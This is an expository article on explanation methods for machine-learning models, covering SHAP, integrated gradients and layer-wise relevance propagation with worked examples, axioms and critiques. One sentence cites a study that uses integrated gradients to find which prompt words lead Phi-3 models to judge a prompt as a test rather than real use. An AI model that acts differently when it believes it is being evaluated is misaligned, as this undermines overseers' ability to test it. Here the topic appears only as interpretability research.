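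The theory behind Kernel SHAP also rules out LIME's penalty on complexity, but the SHAP software, according to its documentation, has selected ten features by default in Kernel SHAP since version 0.47.0. An explanation of a model with 30 features will therefore contain at least 20 scores of zero unless the user changes the setting, and those zeros do not mean that the model ignores the features.

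### The background dataset

The reference data in step 3, called the background dataset, is SHAP's baseline. According to SHAP's documentation, the software simulates a missing feature by replacing its value with the values in the background rows. If the background is a single row of zeros, a missing feature is set to zero. The documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems and a single reference row or a clustered summary for larger ones, since every coalition needs one model run per background row. ModelOriented, which publishes an R package for SHAP values, describes 50 to 500 training rows as typical. It also allows a single row where a natural "off" value exists, as in images of handwritten digits.

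The background determines which comparison the scores explain. Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant's missed payments counted most, at −12, ahead of income at −10. Suppose the lender instead uses only approved applicants as the background, who on average earn 70, owe 25% and have missed 0.2 payments. Income then gets 0.5 × (40 − 70) = −15, missed payments get −14.4 and debt gets −12. The main reason for the refusal is now income instead of missed payments, although the model, applicant and formula are the same.

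### The 2017 tests against LIME and DeepLIFT

Lundberg and Lee backed the theorem with three sets of experiments, which are now mainly of historical interest.

They first compared estimates for two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size. Kernel SHAP came closer to the true Shapley values with fewer model runs than an earlier method that samples feature orders directly. LIME's scores could converge to values quite different from the Shapley values. This confirms that LIME computes something else, but not that it is worse, because the test treated the Shapley values as correct.

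The next test asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide credit in two short stories. In one, a patient's sickness score is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. Thirty people divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the other, three men together earn $1 for each question that the best scorer among them got right. They got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earned $5, which 52 people divided among them. The Shapley formula gives each symptom 1, and gives the men $3, $2 and $0. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods.

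The reviewer who questioned the proof also objected that these stories favoured SHAP, and described a case where it might do worse. Suppose a unit in an image network responds only to a certain pattern and outputs zero for random noise. For a noise image, a person would probably give every pixel zero importance, but SHAP may give positive scores to pixels that happen to resemble the pattern and negative scores to the rest. Agreement with people also measures how plausible an explanation seems to them rather than how faithfully it describes the model.

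Lundberg and Lee's last experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits. They masked the 20% of pixels that each method selected to turn an 8 into a 3, and measured the change in the network's log odds over 20 random images. They gave SHAP and LIME 50,000 samples each and set LIME to score single pixels instead of patches. They reported that methods closer to Shapley values did better, including a revised DeepLIFT that improved on the original. This is the only one of the three experiments that checked the scores against a neural network's behaviour, and it covered one network and 20 images.

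### Whether uniqueness survives the choice of value function

The theorem singles out one set of scores for each value function, but the user has to choose the value function for a model. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that because there are many ways to choose it, the uniqueness result is meaningless as a reason for choosing a method. Even the 2017 paper contains more than one value function. It defines a coalition's value as the model's expected output given the features in the coalition, then approximates this by treating the features as independent.

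The difference can be large. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model returns $y^2$ and ignores a second feature, $x$. In the data, $x = 5$ occurs only when $y = 5$, and the average output is about 2.5. The input to explain is $x = y = 5$, where the output is 25. If the value function is the expected output given the known features, knowing that $x = 5$ reveals that $y = 5$, so $x$ gets half the credit, 11.25, even though the model ignores it. If absent features take their values from a baseline input instead, $x$ gets zero. Both results are Shapley values and satisfy the theorem. In real data on 442 diabetes patients, a linear model ignored seven of its ten features, but the expected-output version gave all seven non-zero scores.

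Sundararajan and Najmi address this by stating the conditions in terms of the model itself. They fix a single baseline input, call the resulting method Baseline Shapley, and prove that it is the only method that satisfies a longer list of conditions. One of these, demand monotonicity, requires that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's score must not fall as the feature rises either. They also prove that if proportionality replaces this condition, integrated gradients becomes the only method that satisfies the list. For the model $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at the input (5, 1) with a baseline of zeros, Baseline Shapley gives scores of 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36. So even with the same baseline, the scores depend on which list of conditions the user prefers.

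Shortcuts for calculating Shapley values can lose the guarantee. Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP speeds up the calculation for neural networks by applying the Shapley rule layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with every input at 1 and a baseline of zeros. Deep SHAP gives the inputs scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two inputs first, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies the last two first. Applying the rule to the whole model at once gives each input 1/3.

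SHAP's users can reasonably reply, as Sundararajan and Najmi themselves do, that the freedom to choose a baseline is useful. A refused applicant can act on an explanation that covers only what they can change, such as their qualifications. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age scores zero and the changeable features account for the difference between the two predictions. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, by Covert, Lundberg and Lee, defends the expected-output version by arguing that it keeps the restricted model as close as possible to the full one. Sarpong and Commey hold that every attribution method rests on assumptions of this kind, so SHAP is no worse than the others as long as its users report theirs.

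These replies are enough to justify using SHAP, but they give up part of the original case for it. The Shapley rule prevents either party from adjusting the division once both have agreed on a comparison, but it still lets the lender choose the comparison that suits it.

### Whether the fairness conditions suit explanations

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, question why an explanation should satisfy these conditions at all. They mainly criticize linearity, which they call additivity, quoting a game theory textbook that describes it as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and dummy. They accept that it makes sense for a model that adds up its weighted features, where a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average,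 but they object to applying it to other models.

If a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent with mean zero, then every coalition except the full set has a value of zero, so all the features get equal scores regardless of their sizes. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5. But adding 1 to the smaller feature would raise the output by 10, while adding 1 to the larger would raise it by only 0.1. The scores therefore don't show which feature to change.

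The scores can also mislead people about how changing a feature would affect the output. Kumar and colleagues consider the model $f(x) = 2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. A person with $x = 1$ gets the highest possible output, 2, while the average output is 0, so the feature scores +2. Any change to $x$ would lower this person's output, but they might conclude from the positive score that a higher $x$ would raise it.

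Their remaining argument is about what people want from an explanation. Research in the social sciences suggests that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and pick out a few causes instead of averaging over all of them. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example about beetles whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, which every long-winged beetle needs, over a mutation that another could replace. Splitting the credit among all three seems to miss this preference, but the Shapley formula partly reflects it. For a beetle with both mutations, compared with one that has neither mutation and the wrong temperature, the formula gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. For a beetle with only one mutation, it gives the temperature and the mutation 1/2 each, so the temperature no longer gets more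 credit.

Defenders of SHAP can reply that Lundberg and Lee's theorem does not assume linearity. It assumes consistency, the condition that a feature should not lose credit when it comes to matter more in every coalition. This is easier to defend, and linearity then follows from the formula. Kumar and colleagues themselves describe a rule that lacks linearity but satisfies the other conditions, and it gives the same score to every feature that affects a linear model's prediction, however large its weight. This reply does not help with the multiplication example, where equal scores follow from symmetry and completeness alone. The best defence there is that an equal split is fair because neither feature contributes anything without the other, and that a reader who wants to know what to change needs a different tool.

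Kumar and colleagues report that other researchers have responded by adapting the method. Merrick and Taly compare the input with chosen reference inputs, so that the scores show why the model gave one output rather than another. Frye and colleagues drop symmetry and average only over orders that put causes before their effects, which requires the user to know something about the causes.

A later critique, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), shows that exact Shapley values can give zero to a feature that is relevant to the prediction and a non-zero score to one that is irrelevant. Averaging can hide a relevant feature. For example, if a feature adds 10 when it comes first and subtracts 10 when it comes second, its score is zero. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats such conflicts as a difference between two legitimate aims. Shapley values describe a feature's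 average importance over many altered versions of the input, while a minimal sufficient subset explains the prediction for this input alone. The subset is a set of features that is enough to produce the prediction, but would not be enough if any feature were removed. Someone checking whether a refusal depended on a postcode may well want the subset.

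## Integrated gradients: adding up gradients between a baseline and the input

SHAP compares an input with a baseline by switching whole features on and off, while integrated gradients moves every feature gradually from its baseline value to its actual value.

### The case for IG

Anyone who can get a network's gradient at one input can compute IG with a short loop. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 gradient calls are usually enough. Each call covers all the features, so the amount of computation does not grow in direct proportion to the number of features. By contrast, computing Shapley values for a 100 by 100 pixel image takes 10,000 model runs to add the 10,000 features in just one order.

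Two networks with the same output for every input have the same gradients, so IG gives them the same attributions. This property is called implementation invariance, and LRP and DeepLIFT lack it. IG also follows from a list of conditions, although mathematicians had to repair that list after 2017.

Researchers have used IG scores to find faults in models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, and several atoms got identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours. This led them to discover that the architecture was not fully combining information about atoms and bonds. In another test, a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

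### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

The simplest gradient method takes the slopes at the input and multiplies them by the feature values. It fails on this one-feature network:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0).$$

The output rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and is flat after that. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the slope at 2 is 0, so the gradient method gives $x$ a score of 0, even though $x$, the only feature, caused the whole rise.

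This problem is called gradient saturation. Suppose a lender's network deducts points for the first missed payment and nothing for later ones. For an applicant who has missed two, the slope for missed payments is zero, even though the applicant lost points for them. The slope correctly shows that a slightly better record would not help, but it does not explain the low score. LIME can fail in the same way, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, because its samples may all fall within the flat region.

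"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" requires attribution methods to satisfy sensitivity, meaning that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and get different predictions, that feature must have a non-zero score.

### The formula, and why the scores add up

IG follows the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. Feature $i$ gets its average slope along that line multiplied by the distance it travels:

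$$a_i(f, x, x') = \underbrace{\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(p(t)\bigr)\,dt}_{\text{average slope}}\;\times\;\underbrace{(x_i - x'_i)}_{\text{distance}} .$$

Here $p(t) = x' + t(x - x')$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line.

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1.

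Completeness follows from two facts of calculus. Let $g(t) = f(x' + t(x - x'))$ be the output at point $t$ on the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the sum of each feature's slope times that feature's distance. Integrating a rate of change gives the total change, so

$$f(x) - f(x') = \int_0^1 g'(t)\,dt = \int_0^1 \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,dt = \sum_i a_i(f, x, x').$$

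The linear loan formula has constant slopes, so IG with the average applicant as the baseline gives the refused applicant the same attributions as before, −10, −9 and −12.

Implementation invariance is also easy to check by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the networks ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which subtract the 1 at different stages but always give the same output. At the input (3, 1), both output 1. Along the straight line from a baseline of zeros to this input, the output is flat for the first half. In the second half, the gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so the averages over the whole line are 0.5 and −0.5. IG therefore attributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to x₁ and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 to x₂ in both networks.

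Completeness requires a stronger condition than the 2017 paper assumed. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that a network can have a gradient almost everywhere and still fail the proof, because the line from the baseline to the input might run entirely through points where there is no gradient. For example, the function max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). They prove completeness for networks whose output has limited steepness and has a gradient at almost every point on the line.

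### How many steps to take

Software replaces the integral with an average over $m$ equally spaced points, the last of which is the input:

$$a_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Bigr).$$

For the saturated example, this gives:

| Steps | Points with a slope of 1 | Score | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
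| 3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

The completeness gap is the difference between the change in output and the sum of the scores. A user can calculate it without knowing the exact integral, because two forward passes give $f(x)$ and $f(x')$. With 3 steps, the scores account for only two-thirds of the rise in output, so the user needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check and say that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the change in output. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network because it was highly non-linear.

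The position of the points matters too. The trapezoidal rule averages the slopes at the two ends of each step. With 3 steps, it gives exactly 1 here, but only because the bend in the function falls in the middle of a step.

A small gap does not guarantee that each score is accurate, because errors can cancel. Suppose a model applies the saturated function to x₁ and x₂ separately, then subtracts the second result from the first. For the input (2, 2) and a baseline of zeros, the correct scores are 1 and −1. Three steps give 0.667 and −0.667, but the gap is still zero. It is safer to also double the number of steps and check whether the individual scores change.

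### What the axioms prove

The straight line is one of many possible routes. A path method follows a route $\gamma(t)$ from the baseline to the input and gives feature $i$ the score $\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$. If the route does not depend on the model, the method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only path methods satisfy all four, citing a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a joint project.

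*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. The theorem assumes that costs never fall when someone demands more and that nobody pays a negative share, whereas a network's output can fall as a feature rises. Without those assumptions, a route that doubles back also satisfies the four conditions, and it can give a negative score to a feature that only ever raises the output. The paper adds a condition called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. The methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and this condition are exactly the averages over routes that never double back.

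Shapley values with a single baseline are also averages over such routes, each of which changes one feature at a time, so this result is not a reason to prefer IG over SHAP.

To single out the straight line, the 2017 paper added symmetry. But symmetry restricts the route only when two features have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Lerma and Lucas construct a route that is straight in that case and curved otherwise, although they see no practical reason to use it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, close the gap with affine scale invariance, which requires that converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius leave the scores unchanged. They give four sets of conditions that only IG satisfies:

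| Distinctive condition | What it requires | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry with affine scale invariance | Interchangeable features score the same, and units do not matter | The method uses a single route that never doubles back |
| Proportionality | If only the features' total matters, scores against a baseline of zeros are proportional to the features' values | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity |
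| Symmetric monotonicity | A feature with steeper slopes everywhere gets at least as much credit per unit of change | Linearity, completeness, dummy; also non-decreasing positivity for ReLU networks |
| Credit by exponent | In a product of powers, scores are proportional to the exponents | Scores for ever closer polynomial approximations approach the scores for the model (smooth models only) |

Lundstrom and colleagues found that Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness result for IG had the same flaw as the 2017 claim. The proportionality row also gives a corrected version of that result.

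These conditions lead to different scores from Shapley values. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ at (2, 2) with a baseline of zeros, Shapley values split the credit equally, while IG gives 100/101 of it to $x_1$. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with the same baseline, Shapley values again split the credit equally, while IG gives it all to $x_1$, which is the smaller feature along the whole path. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer in this second case is somewhat subjective. For the plain product $x_1x_2$, IG also splits the credit equally, so Kumar and colleagues' objection to Shapley values for products applies to IG as well.

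The mathematics is now sound, but it justifies IG only if one accepts one of the distinctive conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that a single best method exists.

### Images and text have no obvious neutral baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the model's output is near zero. A near-zero output is not enough on its own. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly so that a network gives it a score of zero for "elephant", but if that photograph were the baseline, traces of the altered microscope would show up in the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for pictures, and for text they replace each word's embedding with zeros.

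Critics object that neither the black image nor the all-zero embedding is a neutral baseline. IG multiplies each gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that is black in the photograph scores zero against a black baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a blackbird, where the black pixels may be the ones that matter. The all-zero embedding does not correspond to any word. Sundararajan and colleagues accept this, but argue that training tends to give less important words shorter embeddings, so a zero embedding can represent a word with no importance. This argument is reasonable for single words, but it does not show that a network responds sensibly to a whole sentence of near-zero embeddings.

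One response is to average over several baselines. A TensorFlow tutorial averages the results for a black image and a white image. Erion and colleagues proposed expected gradients, which uses training examples as baselines and averages the IG scores over them. The averaged scores sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output for the baselines, which is a modified form of completeness. The training examples serve the same purpose as SHAP's background dataset.

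Users who average over several baselines still have to choose which ones to include. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, measured how well IG's attributions picked out image regions marked by human annotators, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random attributions would get 0.5. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, IG scored 0.655 with a black baseline and 0.689 with an average over two random baselines. On retinal scans, the black baseline did better, scoring 0.833 compared with 0.791 for the random baselines.

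Users can also give up on a neutral baseline and choose one that fits the question, as they can with SHAP. This works well when there is a natural comparison, but photographs and long prompts often have none.

### Noise along the path, and guided IG

IG often gives high scores to scattered pixels far from the object. Kapishnikov and colleagues attribute part of this noise to the straight line between the baseline and the input. As an image brightens from black, it passes through points where the output is very sensitive to irrelevant pixels. The gradients for these pixels should cancel out over the whole line, but they accumulate because neighbouring points tend to have similar gradients.

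Guided IG uses the model's gradients to choose the path from the baseline to the input. At each step, it takes the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, finds the 10% whose gradients are smallest in magnitude, and moves only those towards the input. Changing pixels with large gradients later helps the method avoid adding up large gradients where possible. The path can pass through images unlike any real one, so the user can add anchors, which are points on the straight line between the baseline and the input that the path must pass through.

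With a black baseline, the match with human annotations was as follows:

| Method | ImageNet photographs | Open Images photographs | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

On Open Images, another photograph collection, plain IG did worse than an edge detector that doesn't use the network at all. Guided IG needed anchors on the retinal scans. Agreement with annotators measures only plausibility, since a network may rely on the background. But guided IG also did better than IG when Kapishnikov and colleagues showed the network only the highlighted parts of each image and measured how quickly it recovered its prediction. With 20 anchors, guided IG scored 0.546 against IG's 0.499 for the same ImageNet network.

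Guided IG keeps completeness, dummy and implementation invariance. It generally loses linearity, because the path for the average of two models may differ from the path for either model. Each step also depends on the previous one, so software cannot process the steps for one input in parallel, as it can for IG.

### IG for language models

In a language model, IG moves the embeddings of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) from the baseline to their actual values. Each number in an embedding gets a score, and adding these up gives one score per token while preserving completeness. The user must also choose which output to explain. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses IG with 50 steps to find which words lead Microsoft's Phi-3 models to classify a prompt as a test instead of real use. The output it explains is the difference between the model's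 raw scores for the answers "Evaluation" and "Deployment". It also sets the gradients for the surrounding instructions to zero. The remaining scores omit the instructions' share, so the completeness gap has to be checked before this step.

The baseline problem is worse for text than for images. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, examined the gradients along the line from all-zero embeddings to a real prompt. Near the zero end, where the input resembles nothing in the training data, the gradients were large and fell mostly on the first few tokens. The researchers attribute this to the attention sink, a tendency of language models to attend to the start of a text whatever it contains. In their example, the model predicted "liberal". The gradient at the input highlighted "Columbia", but IG gave disproportionate weight to the early words.

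It is partly a human judgement that "Columbia" was decisive, so their numerical test is more informative. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell, using six models and two tasks. IG beat the simple product of embedding and gradient in three of the twelve combinations, tied in two and lost in seven, once by a tiny margin. It was the best of all the methods at translation with Gemma-3 4B. The test is limited because zeroed tokens are themselves off-distribution inputs, and because 20 steps is the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Still, the results give little reason to spend the extra computation on IG by default for models like these.

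A newer reply to the baseline objection is to train the model to handle missing input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model trained to fill in tokens replaced by a special mask token. Its developers use the mask's embedding as the IG baseline because training has made it represent missing information. They argue that models that generate one token after another have no such baseline. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also masks the prompt to form its baseline, so the scores sum to the effect of inserting the prompt. This is the best answer so far for text, but it is incomplete because each position in training holds either a mask or a real token, never a blend. Only the ends of the path from baseline to input therefore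 resemble the training data.

Researchers also apply IG to parts inside a model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses 64 trapezoidal steps to explain a single attention weight. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for the units in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. Their baseline is the same sentence with the subject's number changed, such as "The parent" for "The parents", so they don't have to find a neutral text. IG with 10 backward passes did worse in almost all settings than RelP, which needs only one. RelP replaces the network's non-linear steps with linear ones that give the same output for the input being explained. It takes one of its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation.

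## Layer-wise relevance propagation: passing the output back through the network

LRP starts with the model's output and divides it among the units in the last hidden layer. It then divides each unit's share among the units below it, and continues until it reaches the input features.

### The case for LRP

A gradient describes how the output would change if the input changed, but a user may want to know which parts of the input produced the output. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, explain the difference with a photograph of a car. The gradient shows which changes to the image would raise or lower the classifier's score for "car", while LRP shows how much each part of the image contributed to that score.

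LRP also takes little compute, needing one forward pass and about one backward pass however many features there are (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). IG usually needs at least 20 backward passes.

In deep networks, LRP can avoid some of the noise in raw gradients. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) mentions numerical instability and "gradient shattering", in which the gradient changes erratically between similar inputs. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adds that gradients may shrink or explode over many layers. LRP keeps the total relevance constant across layers, so scores in different layers are comparable.

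The method has helped researchers find faults in medical models. Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, trained networks to detect three kinds of tumour in images of tissue. A pathologist labelled 8,486 cells, and LRP's heatmaps picked out the cancer cells clearly better than chance for all three kinds. This result depends on the quality of the network as well as the explanation. The researchers tested the explanations more directly by adding an artificial flaw to the images of one class, and the heatmap of a single image revealed that the network was using it.

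### Conservation and the basic rule

Bach and colleagues define LRP by its conservation rule, under which the relevance in each layer must add up to the output:

$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_j R_j^{(l+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(1)} .$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 holds the input features. For a classifier, $f(x)$ is usually the raw score for one class, before the model converts its scores to probabilities.

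The basic rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to it:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_j=\sum_h a_h w_{hj}+b_j .$$

The activation of unit $i$ is $a_i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to unit $j$. Unit $j$ adds a constant bias $b_j$ to its weighted inputs, and $z_j$ is the total before the non-linear step.

Consider a network that returns the smaller of two inputs by computing x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). A single ReLU unit can't pass on x₂ when it is negative, so the network builds x₂ from two units, as ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). At the input (1, 3), the output is 1, and the basic rule divides it like this:

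| Hidden unit | Activation | Contribution to output | Relevance | Share to x₁ | Share to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₂) | 3 | +3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ReLU(−x₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 2 | −2 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last unit has an activation of 2, the sum of +3 from x₂ and −1 from x₁. Its relevance of −2 therefore splits into −2 × 3/2 = −3 for x₂ and −2 × (−1)/2 = +1 for x₁. The final scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which makes sense because x₁ is the smaller input.

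Biases complicate this. For the refused loan applicant, whose score was 27, the basic rule gives income +20, debt −27 and missed payments −16, and leaves the bias, the formula's constant 50 points, unassigned. Bach and colleagues allow the user to share a bias among the inputs, and they split it equally in their example for a linear model. The applicant's relevance scores would then sum to 27, as conservation requires. But missed payments would get −16 + 16.67 = +0.67, a positive relevance score for something that lowered the applicant's total by 16 points.

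### The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules

The basic rule gives extreme scores when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives +101 and −100, its total is 1, and the rule turns one point of relevance into scores of 101 and −100. Over many layers, this can produce large scores of opposite sign that are of little use for explaining the prediction.

Three other rules limit this effect:

- Epsilon: add a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$, so that the denominator is $z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)$. The constant absorbs some of the relevance. *Robust Explainability* (2021) explains that this happens when the contributions to a unit are weak or contradictory.
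- Gamma: replace each weight $w_{ij}$ in the rule with $w_{ij}+\gamma\max(w_{ij},0)$, which makes positive contributions count for more.
- Alpha-beta: divide a share $\alpha$ of the relevance among the positive contributions and a share $\beta$ among the negative ones, with $\alpha+\beta=1$.

Suppose a unit without a bias receives +6 from one input and −4 from another, and has a relevance of 2. The rules divide it as follows:

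| Rule | Score for the +6 input | Score for the −4 input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 4 | −2.67 | 1.33 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = β = 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule passes relevance only through positive contributions. No input can then get more relevance than the unit had, but evidence against the prediction disappears from that layer. Bach and colleagues use α = β = 1/2 to illustrate the conservation law, and in this example these values give a positive score to an input that lowered the total.

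Practitioners mix rules because layers differ in how much their contributions cancel and in how much detail the user needs from them. Hägele and colleagues used the epsilon rule, with ε = 1, in the final classification layer, where it keeps the evidence for and against a tumour separate. In the convolutional layers below, which detect local patterns in the image, they passed relevance back through positive contributions only, which keeps the scores from growing too large. Relevance that is negative in the classification layer stays negative in these layers, so the heatmap can still show evidence against cancer.

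Sarpong and Commey report that such mixtures of rules have been more faithful in tests than any single rule. They place the gamma rule in the upper layers, whereas Hägele and colleagues favoured positive contributions in the lower ones. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) warns that researchers rarely study which settings are best, and that poor settings can make explanations worse.

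### When LRP is the same as gradient times input

In many networks, the epsilon rule is just a way of computing the gradient. To see why, write each unit's relevance as its activation times some factor, $R_i=a_i c_i$. Substituting this into the basic rule gives

$$c_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{a_j}{z_j}\,c_j .$$

A ReLU unit has $a_j=z_j$ when it is on and $a_j=0$ when it is off, so the ratio $a_j/z_j$ is 1 or 0. These are also the slopes of the ReLU, so the formula is the ordinary backward pass for gradients. At the input layer, $c_i$ is the slope for feature $i$, and the feature's score is $c_i$ times its value.

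Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule is equivalent to gradient times input when ReLU is the network's only non-linear step. The equivalence is exact as ε goes to zero, provided the denominator includes any biases. If the network has no biases, the scores also sum to the output, and the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros therefore gives the same scores.

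In a ReLU network, the epsilon rule with a very small ε is as noisy as gradient times input, which weakens part of the case for LRP. Any reduction in noise has to come from a larger ε or from the gamma and alpha-beta rules.

The epsilon rule can also fail where the gradient does. The saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) outputs 1 at x = 2, but its hidden unit outputs zero, so x scores zero and all the relevance goes to the output layer's bias. Arras and colleagues share each bias equally among a unit's inputs. In this network, that gives x a score of 1, the same as IG with a baseline of zero.

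With other activation functions, the epsilon rule differs from the gradient, sometimes by a lot. A sigmoid unit outputs about 0.5 when its total is near zero, so at a total of 0.01 the ratio $a_j/z_j$ is about 50, while the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule did not produce meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid units because the relevance concentrated on a few features.

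### Two networks that compute the same function

The smaller of two inputs can also come from a network that computes x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Call this network B, and call the earlier one, x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), network A. They return the same output for every input. At (1, 3), they get these scores for x₁ and x₂:

| Rule | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0.1, 0.9) | (1, 0) |
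| Positive contributions only | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

In network A, the only positive contribution to the output is the 3 from ReLU(x₂), so the positive-only rule gives x₂ all the credit. In network B, ReLU(x₁) is the only hidden unit that contributes to the output, so x₁ gets all the credit under every rule. Neither network has biases, so the basic rule's scores equal gradient times input. The gradient depends only on the function the network computes, so the basic rule gives the same scores for both networks.

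Giving x₂ some credit is defensible, since replacing it with zero would reduce the output to zero. The problem is that x₂ gets all of the credit in one network and none in the other, even though their outputs always match.

Sundararajan and colleagues made this objection to LRP in 2017. They argue that LRP replaces gradients with larger, discrete steps, for which the chain rule does not generally hold. The scores can then depend on how a network breaks its calculation into stages. Their example is the pair of equivalent ReLU networks that subtract 1 at different stages, for which IG gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 at the input (3, 1). LRP's scores there depend on the biases:

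| Treatment of biases | Subtracts 1 from ReLU(x₁) | Subtracts 1 before the ReLU | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the denominator | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 1 in both |
| Kept in the denominator | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | 2 in both |

The output is 1. Leaving the biases out preserves conservation but breaks implementation invariance, and keeping them in does the reverse.

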